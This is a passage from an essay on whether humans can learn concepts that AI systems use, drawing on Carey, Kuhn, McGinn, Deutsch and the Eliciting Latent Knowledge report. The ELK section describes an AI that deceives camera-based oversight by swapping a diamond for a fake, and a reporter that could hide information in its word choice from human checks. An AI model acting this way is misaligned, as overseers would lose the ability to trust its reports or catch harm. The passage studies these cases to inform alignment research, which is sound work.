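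Infants begin with two ways of representing quantity. One tracks individual objects, up to three or four at a time. The other estimates the size of larger collections, but too coarsely to tell ten from eleven. The innate capacity for language adds distinctions like singular and plural. None of these can represent exactly seven, or the idea that each number is one more than the last.

Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite "one, two, three, four" and go through the motions of counting. Carey calls this list a placeholder structure because its words have a fixed order but, at first, no more numerical meaning than "a, b, c, d". The child first works out that "one" applies to a single object, and takes every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later she learns what "two" means, and after that "three" and "four", by matching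 each word to a remembered set of that size. A child who knows only "one" and "two" can't produce a set of five objects on request. She does equally badly on quite different tests of the same numbers, which suggests she lacks the concept and isn't just confused by one task.

The child forms the new concept by comparing two sequences. She notices that the first words of the memorised list are also her words for sets of one, two, three and four. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. She infers that this holds for the whole list, so each number word refers to one more than the word before it. "Seven" then means exactly seven to her, although none of the representations she started with could have expressed that. This happens a year and a half to two years after she first learns to recite the list.

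Carey finds the same pattern in the history of science. Johannes Kepler suspected that the sun somehow caused the planets to move, and coined the term *vis motrix* as a placeholder for whatever was responsible. Over the years he gave it content through analogies with light and magnetism, and the idea became a forerunner of Newton's gravity. Kepler had to invent his placeholder. People learning a machine concept would be more like children, who get their placeholders from adults, because researchers can give a feature of a network a new name, or neologism, and show when it is active before anyone understands it.

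#### Objections to Carey's account

Carey's critics dispute both her evidence and what it proves. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey reports that some commentators doubted that children's thinking ever changes as radically as she claimed, while others thought such changes were far more common than she did. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children come to understand whole numbers by mapping half-understood symbols onto the world, and considers other ways language might help them. Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, question whether infants' abilities with quantities lead to the later concept of number. If these critics are right, Carey has the wrong mechanism, which would matter to anyone designing lessons to teach machine concepts. But it wouldn't support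 the assumption that human vocabulary is fixed, because children do become able to use numbers they could not use before.

Rey raises a deeper problem, which is that the child must think of the right analogy to get from four to the whole list. Rule and Piantadosi note that Carey doesn't specify which analogies a child can consider. If the right one was available from the start, Fodor could answer that the concept of number was too. Rey therefore agrees that what a mind can put to use grows, but he thinks Carey hasn't shown that what it could express in principle does. Carey replies that if people possess every concept they have the potential to develop, everyone possesses all their future concepts at birth. She calls this idea of possession "unproblematic, but empty".

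The dispute between Rey and Carey hardly matters for legibility. An overseer who has only the potential to grasp some feature of a network can't check a decision that depends on it until she can use the concept, whether she acquires it through learning, triggering or something else.

### Learning a concept that has no translation

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, found a similar gap between definition and understanding when he read old scientific texts. Passages in Aristotle made no sense to him until he realised that the word translated as "motion" covered every change of state, not only changes of position. In 1962 Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend began to describe some successive scientific theories as incommensurable. Kuhn's *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) explains that they meant terms like "force" and "mass" change their meaning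 along with the theory, so that nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* says that this failure affects only small groups of interdependent terms, and that in Kuhn's later view a new theory's statements can be nonsense in the older vocabulary.

Students nonetheless learn such terms every year. Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how they learn Newton's concepts of force, mass and weight, and says definitions play a negligible part. The students must already be able to talk about objects, places, times and accelerations. A teacher then shows them examples of force, such as muscular effort or a stretched spring, and has to overcome the strong intuition, shared by children and followers of Aristotle, that a falling stone or a spinning top moves freely. For Newton,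 forces act on both, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed is free of force. Nobody can show students a perfect example of such motion on Earth, so the teacher has to describe it using Newton's first law.

Students learn the term "mass" together with Newton's second law, F = ma, because the law both describes how bodies behave and gives students a way to measure mass, by dividing a known force by the acceleration it produces. The law of gravity then completes their concept of weight. No student can master force, mass or weight first and use it to define the other two.

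Putnam thought Kuhn's position was incoherent because Kuhn claimed that nobody could translate certain old ideas, then described them at length in modern English. Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends Kuhn by distinguishing translation, which is a relation between two languages, from understanding, which is a relation between a person and a language. Translation fails if one language can't express what the other can, but a person can understand a language without translating it. Children learn to understand their first language this way, and a bilingual person can follow one of her languages without translating it into the other. Kuhn held that a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another with enough imagination and effort.

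Sankey also considers the principle that any natural language can express anything people can think, which would mean that people could translate whatever they could understand. He is willing to grant the principle if languages can grow without limit, but points out that it is then trivial, because speakers can always add the missing terms. The view that existing words suffice is similarly easy to defend if people may add words whenever they get stuck, but it then assumes a vocabulary that can grow.

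People can therefore learn some concepts that they can't define. If researchers fail to describe a machine concept in plain language, that is only weak evidence that people couldn't learn it from well-chosen examples.

Kuhn's students have a teacher who already uses the terms, picks their examples and corrects their mistakes. No person can do this for a concept that only a machine uses, so the machine has to supply the examples, and at first nobody can tell whether the learners have understood the concept or picked up a similar one. The concept must also be within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. An expert may be able to learn a concept that most people can't.

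The rule about larger vocabularies requires people to keep their old concepts, but they may struggle to use them alongside new ones. Kuhn thought that a person could add the terms of an incompatible theory but had to keep them strictly apart from their other terms. A historian can do this by using Aristotle's concepts while reading him and returning to modern physics afterwards. A doctor who has to use old and new concepts together in one diagnosis may find it much harder to keep them apart.

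### Whether some concepts are closed to people for good

Carey and Kuhn show that people can learn some concepts they could not have defined, but not that they can learn every such concept. Several prominent thinkers believe that human understanding has permanent limits. In *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, Boudry (2017) gives their usual analogy, which is that a dog will never understand prime numbers and human brains probably have blind spots too. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they can never solve.

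The philosopher Colin McGinn developed the idea furthest. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. He compares this with perception, where different species perceive different properties and none perceives them all. His main example is how the brain gives rise to consciousness, which he thinks has a natural explanation that people will never find. Fodor, who also believed in cognitive limits, reviewed McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, in *Too hard for our kind of mind*. He summarized McGinn's view as saying that people are either not smart enough for the problem or "smart in the wrong way".

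The comparison with perception is weaker than it looks. No human eye can see radio waves, but physicists have the concept of a radio wave and build instruments to detect them. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a related objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, arguing that McGinn needs to show that people can't represent the answer at all, not just that they can't grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics conflicts with the way people ordinarily picture objects, yet physicists can state it and use it. McGinn also argues from the structure of the mind, which he takes to consist of specialised modules, but Pérez argues that this case is inconclusive too.

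McGinn's examples of closure are philosophical problems: consciousness, the self and free will. Even if he is right about all of them, people may still be able to learn concepts that would help them read medical scans or design drugs.

#### Deutsch's reply

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In *The beginning of infinity* (2011), he argues that explanations have unlimited reach, subject only to the laws of physics. He calls people "universal explainers", and in an interview with Nautilus he extends the word "people" to any beings that can create explanations. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* connects this to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a single general-purpose machine can perform any computation that any other machine can. If human minds are universal in the same way, people could in principle understand any explanation an AI system has. DYEL's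 *Universal explainers* adds that people would need enough time and the right knowledge, and that they differ in speed and memory.

Rule and Piantadosi use the same idea against Fodor. They argue that human minds can in principle express any computation, so if concepts are computations, people have no expressive power left to gain. Their evidence is that people learn general-purpose programming languages and can reason about what programs will do. But human memory and time are limited, and learning brings particular concepts within those limits.

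A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs about 8 billion multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. Someone who did one multiplication a second on paper, day and night, would need about 250 years, and she would then know which word came out but not why. To understand why, she would need a much shorter explanation that also worked for new cases. The Church–Turing thesis does not guarantee that every useful machine concept has such an explanation.

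Deutsch's claim covers only what has an explanation. According to the summary *Book Review*, a good explanation in his sense accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. A network may rely on a pattern that predicts well but has no such explanation, only a huge number of small regularities. People might be unable to learn that pattern even if Deutsch is right about every explanation.

A review of his book at Fourmilab gives two ways people might explain everything. They can persist with conjecture and criticism, or they can build tools to help, including computers and perhaps descendants with superior minds. If those descendants do the understanding, however, people have built something that has the concept without acquiring it themselves, which is the situation the bottleneck argument describes.

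### Closed in principle or too large to learn

McGinn and Deutsch disagree about what is possible in principle, but a concept can be learnable in principle and still be out of reach in practice. Rule and Piantadosi offer a measure that covers both cases. Let T be the total information needed to specify a concept, and R the information that a particular learner still has to take in before she can use it. The degree to which she already possesses the concept is then:

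possession = T − R

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. A word processor with only a keyboard needs the user to supply nearly all of it. If the program also has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which inserts one chapter, the user supplies only the order of the chapters. There are 19! possible orders, so this takes log₂(19!) ≈ 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, it takes about 52,000 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 because they used natural logarithms instead of base 2.) All three programs can display any text, but they need very different amounts of information from the user. In the same way, two people with equal potential may need very different amounts of teaching to learn the same concept.

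R can also be larger than T, so the learner has to take in more information than the concept contains. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that this is true of relativity, because people are inclined to think about space and time as Newton did and must overcome that habit. R is infinite for a concept that is closed in McGinn's sense. Rule and Piantadosi's example is the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that learns from the night sky which way is north. No amount of information would enable the mechanism it uses to learn this to form the concept of a carburettor.

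A concept that is merely too large has a finite R that exceeds what one person can learn in a lifetime or hold in mind at once. If a body of knowledge would take 200 years to study but divides into separate concepts, a team can share it, as engineers do with an airliner that none of them understands in full. Sharing helps less when a single concept is too big to hold in mind. Ten people who each know a tenth of a 625-part definition can check a decision together, but none of them can recognise when the concept applies. They would need intermediate concepts that break the definition into manageable pieces, and such concepts may not exist.

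Until recently, the debate about closure, the view that some concepts are beyond human learning, had little evidence, because anyone who could state such a concept would already have learned it. A machine that uses a concept that people seem unable to learn would provide a test. If teaching the concept improved the performance of other programs, but no person improved despite years of good teaching, closure would become more plausible. It would still be unproven, since a better teaching method might succeed.

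### What an unlearnable part would cost

If people can never learn some of the concepts a machine can use, a form of the bottleneck argument still applies even when the human vocabulary can grow. This version replaces the premise that the vocabulary doesn't grow to match the machine's with the weaker premise that it can't grow to include every useful concept. The permanent part of the performance loss from legibility is then C(learnable).

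In the earlier example of medical scans, an unrestricted system reached 90% accuracy, and a legible one using current concepts reached 80%. Suppose that a legible system could reach 89.5% once doctors had learned everything they could. Learning would then close 9.5 points of the gap, and the remaining half point would be permanent. If the legible system could reach only 81%, nine of the ten points would be permanent.

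The permanent loss in performance from using only concepts people can learn depends on how much the unlearnable ones would have helped, not on how many there are. If people can't learn a machine's exact concept but can learn another that works almost as well, the loss is small. But a single unlearnable concept could cause a large loss if several learnable ones were useful only in combination with it. McGinn's arguments, even if sound, would show only that some concepts are unlearnable, and the permanent loss could still be close to zero. It would grow as machines improve only if later systems gained more and more from concepts that people can't learn or replace with learnable ones.

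## When the vocabulary can grow: comparing two rates

Even if people could learn every useful concept that machines have, learning them would take time, and a legible system would perform worse in the meantime. If machines found valuable concepts faster than people could learn them, the loss might keep growing even though people could learn any one of them. The bottleneck argument can therefore hold without a fixed vocabulary if its supporters can show that people learn too slowly to keep up.

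*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, gives the fullest account of this problem in AI alignment. It is about how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. One obvious approach is to help people learn whatever the system has learned, and the paper explains how that could fail.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It controls a building full of sensors and machinery, and it can predict what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through possible plans, people judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the footage alone. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can look just as good on camera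 as one that stops a thief.

To predict the footage correctly, the part of the system that does so, the predictor, must somehow have represented the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. But people can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor represents gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. The training data therefore doesn't favour the translating reporter, even though only that reporter would reveal a theft that people can't detect.

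In one example, a plan corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows. Nobody could label this case correctly, because the human vocabulary lacks the physics behind it, but people could label it correctly if they learned that physics.

### Whether assisted science can keep up with training

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider using AI to improve people's understanding. They use "doing science" loosely to mean all the ways people normally extend their picture of the world, including reading, schooling, argument and experiment. AI assistants could speed this up and expand its scale. To give the idea its best chance, Christiano and colleagues assume the assistants are honest and explain their findings as well as they can with the time and resources available.

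Christiano and colleagues object that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments to the network's internal numbers, each of which reduces its errors a little. Scientists also revise their beliefs step by step, but each step has to make sense to them. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. Science could take less effort for some kinds of knowledge, and gradient descent could take less for others.

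They give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might be far cheaper to train than a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists might then make their best predictions with large networks that they know to be accurate but do not otherwise understand.

This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that developers could use and still compete in the market. They allow it only slightly more computing than it takes to train the same system without safeguards, and ideally the extra computing would grow more slowly than the computing needed for training. In an invented example, training the vault system takes 100 units of computing, and the developers can use 10 more for safety. If assisted science needs 1,000 units to teach people everything the system has learned, 10 units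 will teach them only part of it, and the system could still exploit the rest.

The rates in this objection are amounts of knowledge per unit of computing, so the objection could hold even if people learned very quickly. It also counts all the computing used for teaching against one system, but people who have learned a physical principle can use it to oversee later systems too. If the 1,000 units are spread over 100 systems, each system accounts for 10, which the developers in the example could spare. How much sharing helps depends on whether later systems keep using the same concepts.

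### Imitative generalisation and ontology mismatch

If gradient descent finds useful knowledge more efficiently than science does, people could perhaps use it to choose what they should believe, which is the idea behind imitative generalisation. An algorithm learns to estimate what a person with AI help would predict after adopting a given change to their picture of the world. It then searches for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes people find implausible. People adopt that change, operate the vault with their new understanding and label the results for the reporter.

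In the medical scan example, the algorithm might search for a set of notes on how to read the scans. It would estimate how a doctor who accepted each set would judge the scans, and keep the set that led to the most correct diagnoses. The doctors would not have to discover what is in the notes on their own. Christiano and colleagues stress that the method is speculative, and that some changes would be too large for one person to take in without help.

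Even if the method worked, it might produce an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things and properties someone uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could add new knowledge about transistors without changing what they mean by "diamond" and "robber". But in the worst case, the ontology that predicts best contains no diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the camera footage very well but could no longer say whether the diamond was safe. They might also keep the familiar words but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

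An ontology mismatch is an extreme case of restructuring, in which people lose old concepts as they gain new ones, so a larger vocabulary is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as a smaller one. People would also need the lost concepts for more than prediction. They want to know about the diamond because they care about it, whether or not the concept of a diamond improves a forecast.

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways an AI's concepts could fail to match people's. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects. They consider this unlikely and relatively easy to handle, since people could work out how the atoms make up the objects. An AI might instead forecast social change from principles that leave out what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which no part of the AI's thinking is recognisable to a person as an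 abstraction. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest on the problem, also lists arbitrarily severe mismatches among the features that make it hard.

### Understanding a finished model

People may not need to discover everything a network has learned before they can understand it. They can study the trained network directly and watch how it makes predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the program that simulates our universe. They suggest that humanity might take tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules from scratch. By watching it run, people might take only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday things, because the right match might "click into place".

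The analogy weakens the case that science can't keep up, because it separates the effort of discovering a concept from the effort of learning it. Gradient descent may be a much more efficient way to find a concept, but people only have to learn it from a system that already has it, just as a student can learn in a term what took its discoverer decades to work out.

But the figure of a few years is only a guess, and developers may replace a system sooner. Recognising which part of a program corresponds to a diamond also requires less than learning the program's own concepts. Christiano and colleagues don't expect people to have time to carry out the full study. They want a description of how people would recognise the correct match for any network that might arise, which they could use as a target for training the reporter. They had no such description in 2021.

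If Christiano and colleagues succeeded, people would not need to learn the machine's concepts at all. They ask only for what they call narrow elicitation, which means honest answers to questions people can already understand. They imagine an AI that knows about viruses working for people who think bad air, or miasma, causes flu. The AI wouldn't have to teach them about germs. In their vault example, the reporter could say that the diamond is gone without explaining the trick with the transistors.

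A system like this would not be legible in the sense used here, since its decisions would still depend on machine-only concepts. The approach would avoid the loss of performance that comes with legibility by dropping the premise that a safe system may not use such concepts. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people who are safe can go on learning and leave the harder questions to their future selves. People could then learn slowly without making the systems perform worse.

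### Worst cases and later replies

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing two roles, a builder who proposes a training method and a breaker who looks for a situation where it fails. A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, defeats a method. They do this because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards and leave no time to develop another. They concede that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

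Their objection therefore shows that assisted science could fall behind, but not that it probably will. That possibility is enough to rule out a guarantee of safety, but not to support the bottleneck argument's prediction that the performance lost to legibility will grow.

The contest that followed in early 2022 did little to settle the matter. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The main families of proposals suggested ways to train an honest reporter, and the judges grouped them by the counterexamples that defeated them. One family rewarded reporters whose answers changed little when the world changed little. This approach fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes what it describes.

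*ELK contest submission*, a prize-winning entry by Victoria Krakovna with Varma and Kumar, came close to proposing a concept bottleneck. It suggested making the system predict from the reporter's answers. A reporter that only said what people would believe would discard much of the system's information and make the predictions worse, while an honest reporter would discard less. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Concept bottleneck models that identify birds seem to leak information in a similar way.

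Some scientists, such as the physicist Matthew Schwartz, think that people should stop trying to keep up. Schwartz writes that the desire to understand AI in human terms is instinctive but will become increasingly hard to satisfy, and he regards the attempt as short-sighted and a sign of anthropocentric bias. His forecast about the two rates could turn out to be right. But even if the gap in understanding widens, the loss of performance may not grow, because it also depends on how much the missing concepts are worth.

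### A simple model of two growing vocabularies

The following model is an invented illustration, with no data behind it. Rank all the concepts that are useful for some task from the most valuable to the least, and suppose that the i-th concept adds this much to performance:

value of concept i = i^(−a)

The number a sets how steeply the values fall. If a is 2, the first three concepts are worth 1, 1/4 and 1/9. If a is 1, they are worth 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and if a is 1/2, they are worth 1, 0.71 and 0.58. Suppose that people know the first N_h concepts and the machine knows the first N_m. The legibility cost is then the total value of the concepts that only the machine knows:

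C = sum of i^(−a) from i = N_h + 1 to i = N_m

The human vocabulary starts with 10 concepts and the machine's with 1,000. The table compares a case where both grow tenfold with one where the human vocabulary doubles and the machine's grows a thousandfold.

| Steepness a | Cost at the start (10 and 1,000) | Both grow tenfold (100 and 10,000) | People double, machine grows a thousandfold (20 and 1,000,000) |
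|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 10.8 |
| 1/2 | 57 | 180 | 1,991 |

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. When both vocabularies grow tenfold, the number of machine-only concepts rises from 990 to 9,900 in every row, but the performance loss falls by about nine-tenths if a is 2, hardly changes if a is 1, and more than triples if a is 1/2.

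Replacing the sums with integrals shows why. The cost is approximately:

- 1/N_h − 1/N_m, if a = 2
- ln(N_m / N_h), if a = 1
- 2(√N_m − √N_h), if a = 1/2

Suppose the machine's vocabulary grows from 1,000 concepts to 10,000, and people start with 10. If a is 1, the cost depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two vocabularies, so people can keep it from rising by growing about tenfold too, to 105 concepts. If a is 1/2, their vocabulary has to grow by a much larger percentage than the machine's, to about 5,130 concepts. If a is 2, one additional concept is more than enough.

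For any a above 1, there is a limit to the cost that does not depend on the machine:

C < 1 / ((a − 1) · N_h^(a − 1))

If a is 2, this limit is 1/N_h. People who know 10 concepts always lose less than 0.1, and people who know 100 lose less than 0.01, even if the machine's vocabulary is infinite. This is because the concepts people have not learned have a finite total value, and a faster machine can only gain that value sooner. As long as people keep learning, the limit keeps falling towards zero, though it may fall very slowly. If a is 1.1, people who start with 10 concepts have to reach 10,240 to halve the limit.

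On a task with a maximum score, the total value of the concepts can't grow without limit, so a power law with a ≤ 1 must eventually break down. It could still describe the concepts that machines find over the next few years, and in open-ended work a slow decline in value could last much longer. When Stammer and colleagues built concept lists one entry at a time, the early entries helped most, which suggests a fairly steep decline on ordinary image tasks. But their target was the accuracy of an existing model, so the result is only weak evidence about open-ended work.

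Whether the loss gets worse can also depend on whether it is measured as an amount or as a share of the total. If a is 1/2 and both vocabularies grow tenfold, the loss rises from 57 to 180. But the total value of the machine's concepts also grows, and people's share of it rises slightly, from 8% to 9%. A company that needs to stay within a fixed percentage of its rivals would be no worse off, even though the number of useful drugs that a legible system fails to find would triple.

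### What could make the model wrong

The model assumes that the values of separate concepts add up, although a concept can be worth more or less in combination with others. It also assumes that people and machines acquire the most valuable concepts first. This is a strong assumption, because the concepts that help most may be the hardest to explain.

Suppose a is 2, but people learn 10 of the machine's 1,000 concepts at random. On average they miss 99% of the total value, so the expected performance loss is 1.63, compared with 0.094 if they learn the 10 most valuable concepts. If they later know a random 100 out of 10,000, the expected loss is still 1.63, even though their vocabulary has grown tenfold. Learning everything except the most valuable concept would leave a loss of 1, more than ten times the loss from knowing only the best 10. Choosing the right concepts to teach can therefore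 matter more than teaching many of them.

A real system might also make a late discovery as valuable as the best concept on the list, perhaps a new scientific theory, whereas the model assumes that later discoveries are always worth less than earlier ones. If a is 2 and both vocabularies have grown tenfold, one such discovery raises the performance loss from 0.010 to 1.010 until people learn it. Supporters of the bottleneck argument could therefore accept that most machine concepts are worth little and still expect a growing loss, provided that the machine keeps finding very valuable ones faster than people can learn them.

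In the model, the human vocabulary is the top part of the machine's, so people can advance along a shared list. If there is an ontology mismatch, and the machine's best concepts replace the human ones instead of extending them, no such list exists. People might have to learn a large group of connected concepts before any of them became useful, so the performance lost by keeping the AI legible could stay high for years and then drop suddenly.

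### Permanent loss, waiting and teaching

At any moment, the permanent loss, C(learnable), is only part of the loss of performance. The rest is the waiting loss, which comes from the backlog, the concepts that people could learn but have not yet learned:

C(current) = C(learnable) + [C(current) − C(learnable)]

The expression in brackets is the waiting loss. Beyond this loss, teaching takes learners' time, work to prepare lessons, and computing to find and explain the concepts. Putting more resources into teaching can shorten the wait but can't reduce the permanent loss.

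In the earlier example of medical scans, learning could close 9.5 points of the 10-point gap, and the last half point was a permanent loss. Suppose hospitals read 100,000 scans a year with the legible system. The permanent loss causes 500 extra mistakes a year. The waiting loss starts at 9.5 points, and if it shrinks steadily to nothing over two years, it causes 9,500 extra mistakes in total. The permanent loss takes 19 years to cause as many. If 1,000 doctors each study for 50 hours, learning also takes 50,000 hours of their time.

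In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, similarly divides the burdens of making AI systems safe. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with a system that nobody has tried to align. A development tax is the additional labour and computing, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Permanent and waiting losses are both performance taxes, and teaching is a development tax. Developers can avoid some of the waiting loss by postponing release until people have learned more, but this adds a time-to-deployment tax.

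AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date. It rates training AI systems to have human values as very good on performance and fairly good on cost, but poor on date, because the method would probably take longer to get right. Teaching people machine concepts could likewise produce good systems at a reasonable price, but too late to compete.

Leike's essay also has a more encouraging implication for teaching. He considers AI systems that do alignment research for each new generation of AI. If that research would normally cost 1% of the new system's development budget, even a 1,000% tax on it would raise the total to only 11%. AI systems that prepare lessons are in a similar position because they don't have to compete with other products, so developers could run them very inefficiently if each generation required little teaching. However, Leike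 warns that performance taxes can compound if each generation's tax is larger than the last.

### Concepts that arrive too late for a system

The calculation for the hospitals assumed that the legible system improved as soon as the doctors learned something. In practice, developers have to build a system around the concepts people understand at the time, and the system can't use concepts doctors learn later until someone retrains or replaces it. Hospitals that replaced their system only at the end of the two years would lose the full 9.5 points throughout, and the waiting loss would cause 19,000 additional mistakes instead of 9,500.

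This delay could be short for some designs. For example, the developers of a concept bottleneck model might add one concept and retrain only part of the model. But if people can learn a machine's concepts only by studying the finished machine, their vocabulary will always be at least one generation behind.

Because of this delay, even people who learn everything from every finished system could face a growing performance loss if the value of new concepts declines slowly. Suppose that each generation of unrestricted systems has ten times as many concepts as the last, and that people learn all of them before developers build the next generation. When the unrestricted system has 1,000 concepts, the legible one has 100, and a generation later they have 10,000 and 1,000. If a is 2, the loss falls from 0.009 to 0.0009. If a is 1, it stays at 2.3, and if a is 1/2, it rises from 43 to 137.

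Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that assisted science would most likely happen alongside training, so that people improved their understanding while the network developed its own. This could shorten the delay, but because the network would still be changing, some of what people learned about it might be out of date by the time training finished.

Late learning is more useful for oversight. If an opaque system is already in use, people who learn one of its concepts can immediately start checking the decisions that depend on it. The system performs no better, but it becomes less opaque. What they learn may also help with every later system that uses the same concept, so each new generation of systems requires less teaching. If the next generation uses different concepts, people have to start again.

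### Why the number of features doesn't measure a rate

Applying the model to real systems would require counting the concepts that machines discover and the concepts that people learn each year. A tool such as a sparse autoencoder could supply the machine's count, since it can extract thousands or millions of features from a network, but researchers set the maximum number of features before they run it. If they allow ten times as many, one feature for dogs may split into separate features for different breeds, which raises the count even though the network hasn't changed.

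A longer list can cover less, as the experiment with the imaginary robots showed. Many extracted features correspond to things people already know, and others may be useless for any task people care about, so a discovery rate should count only concepts that are new to people and useful.

Counting a network's concepts also requires agreement on how to divide the network into parts. Christiano and colleagues ask how complicated people's interpretations of a network will have to become, and how researchers should decide which interpretation is correct. The hardest cases are those in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal activity. An interpretation can then be more complex than the network's own predictor, which makes it easy for researchers to read into the network whatever structure they hope to find. Two research teams could divide the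 same network differently and report different numbers of concepts, with no agreed way to choose between them.

Using the wrong unit can change the result a great deal. Suppose that the 1,000 "concepts" the machine has at the start of the model are really features, and that ten features make up one human-sized concept. The machine then has only 100 concepts, and if a is 1, the performance loss is 2.3 instead of 4.6. Human learning is measured in other units, such as hours of study or years of practice, and no fixed number of features corresponds to an hour.

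Performance is a better common unit than concepts, because nobody has to decide what counts as one concept. Researchers could measure how many points the best unrestricted system gains on a task each year, and how many points a legible system gains from what people learn in that year. Subtracting the second gain from the first gives the year's change in the performance lost to legibility. To measure one lesson's contribution, they could test people before and after it, as in Schut and colleagues' teaching test.

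Points on different tasks are still not comparable, since ten points of accuracy on medical scans may matter more than ten points at chess. Leike suggests measuring a loss of performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a safer system can match a less safe one by producing two answers and keeping the better one, it uses twice the computing when it runs, and its tax is 100%. This works when more computing can make up for the missing concepts. A system that lacks a concept it needs might never catch up, however many answers it produces, and its tax would then be infinite.

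## Machine discoveries that people have learned

A person has learned a concept from a machine if the teaching lets her handle new cases of a kind she couldn't handle before. The cases have to be new because she could answer old ones from memory. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed this kind of test in *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), which set three standards for learning programs. A program meets the weak standard if it performs better after studying data, and the strong standard if it can also write down what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong standard requires the program to teach people its discovery, so that they perform better than people who studied the same data without its help.

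That comparison makes the standard demanding, since people often improve through practice alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested a program that had learned a rule about how several things were related. People could not discover the rule from examples alone, but could apply it correctly when given the program's definition.

Machine explanations can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) gave people rules that a program had learned for a simple two-player game. Some explanations helped, while others left people playing worse than those who had taught themselves. Ai and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to take in and takes less mental effort to follow than working out the answer directly. People may try to use an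 unhelpful concept and fail, though an ideal learner would ignore it.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The programs in those experiments produced short, readable rules, but AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is neither short nor readable. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four grandmasters. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

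AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. From a given position, the search produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. The network represents every position along a line as a long list of numbers, its internal activity. Schut and colleagues looked for a set of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher weighted total than a rejected one:

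minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept leaves out whatever is irrelevant. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version has to require the preferred line's total to be higher by some margin. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with lines that left it a move or two later, which makes it less likely that one set of weights mixes several ideas.

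The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so they used positions where two versions of the program, rated 75 points apart, chose different moves. They then filtered the results twice.

The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line fitted the concept's weights. They chose a student that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students trained on a concept reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of AlphaZero's ordinary training.

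This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the requirement that the student must not already know the concept, and they say that some or many of the original candidates represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. The figure is therefore not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that are unteachable.

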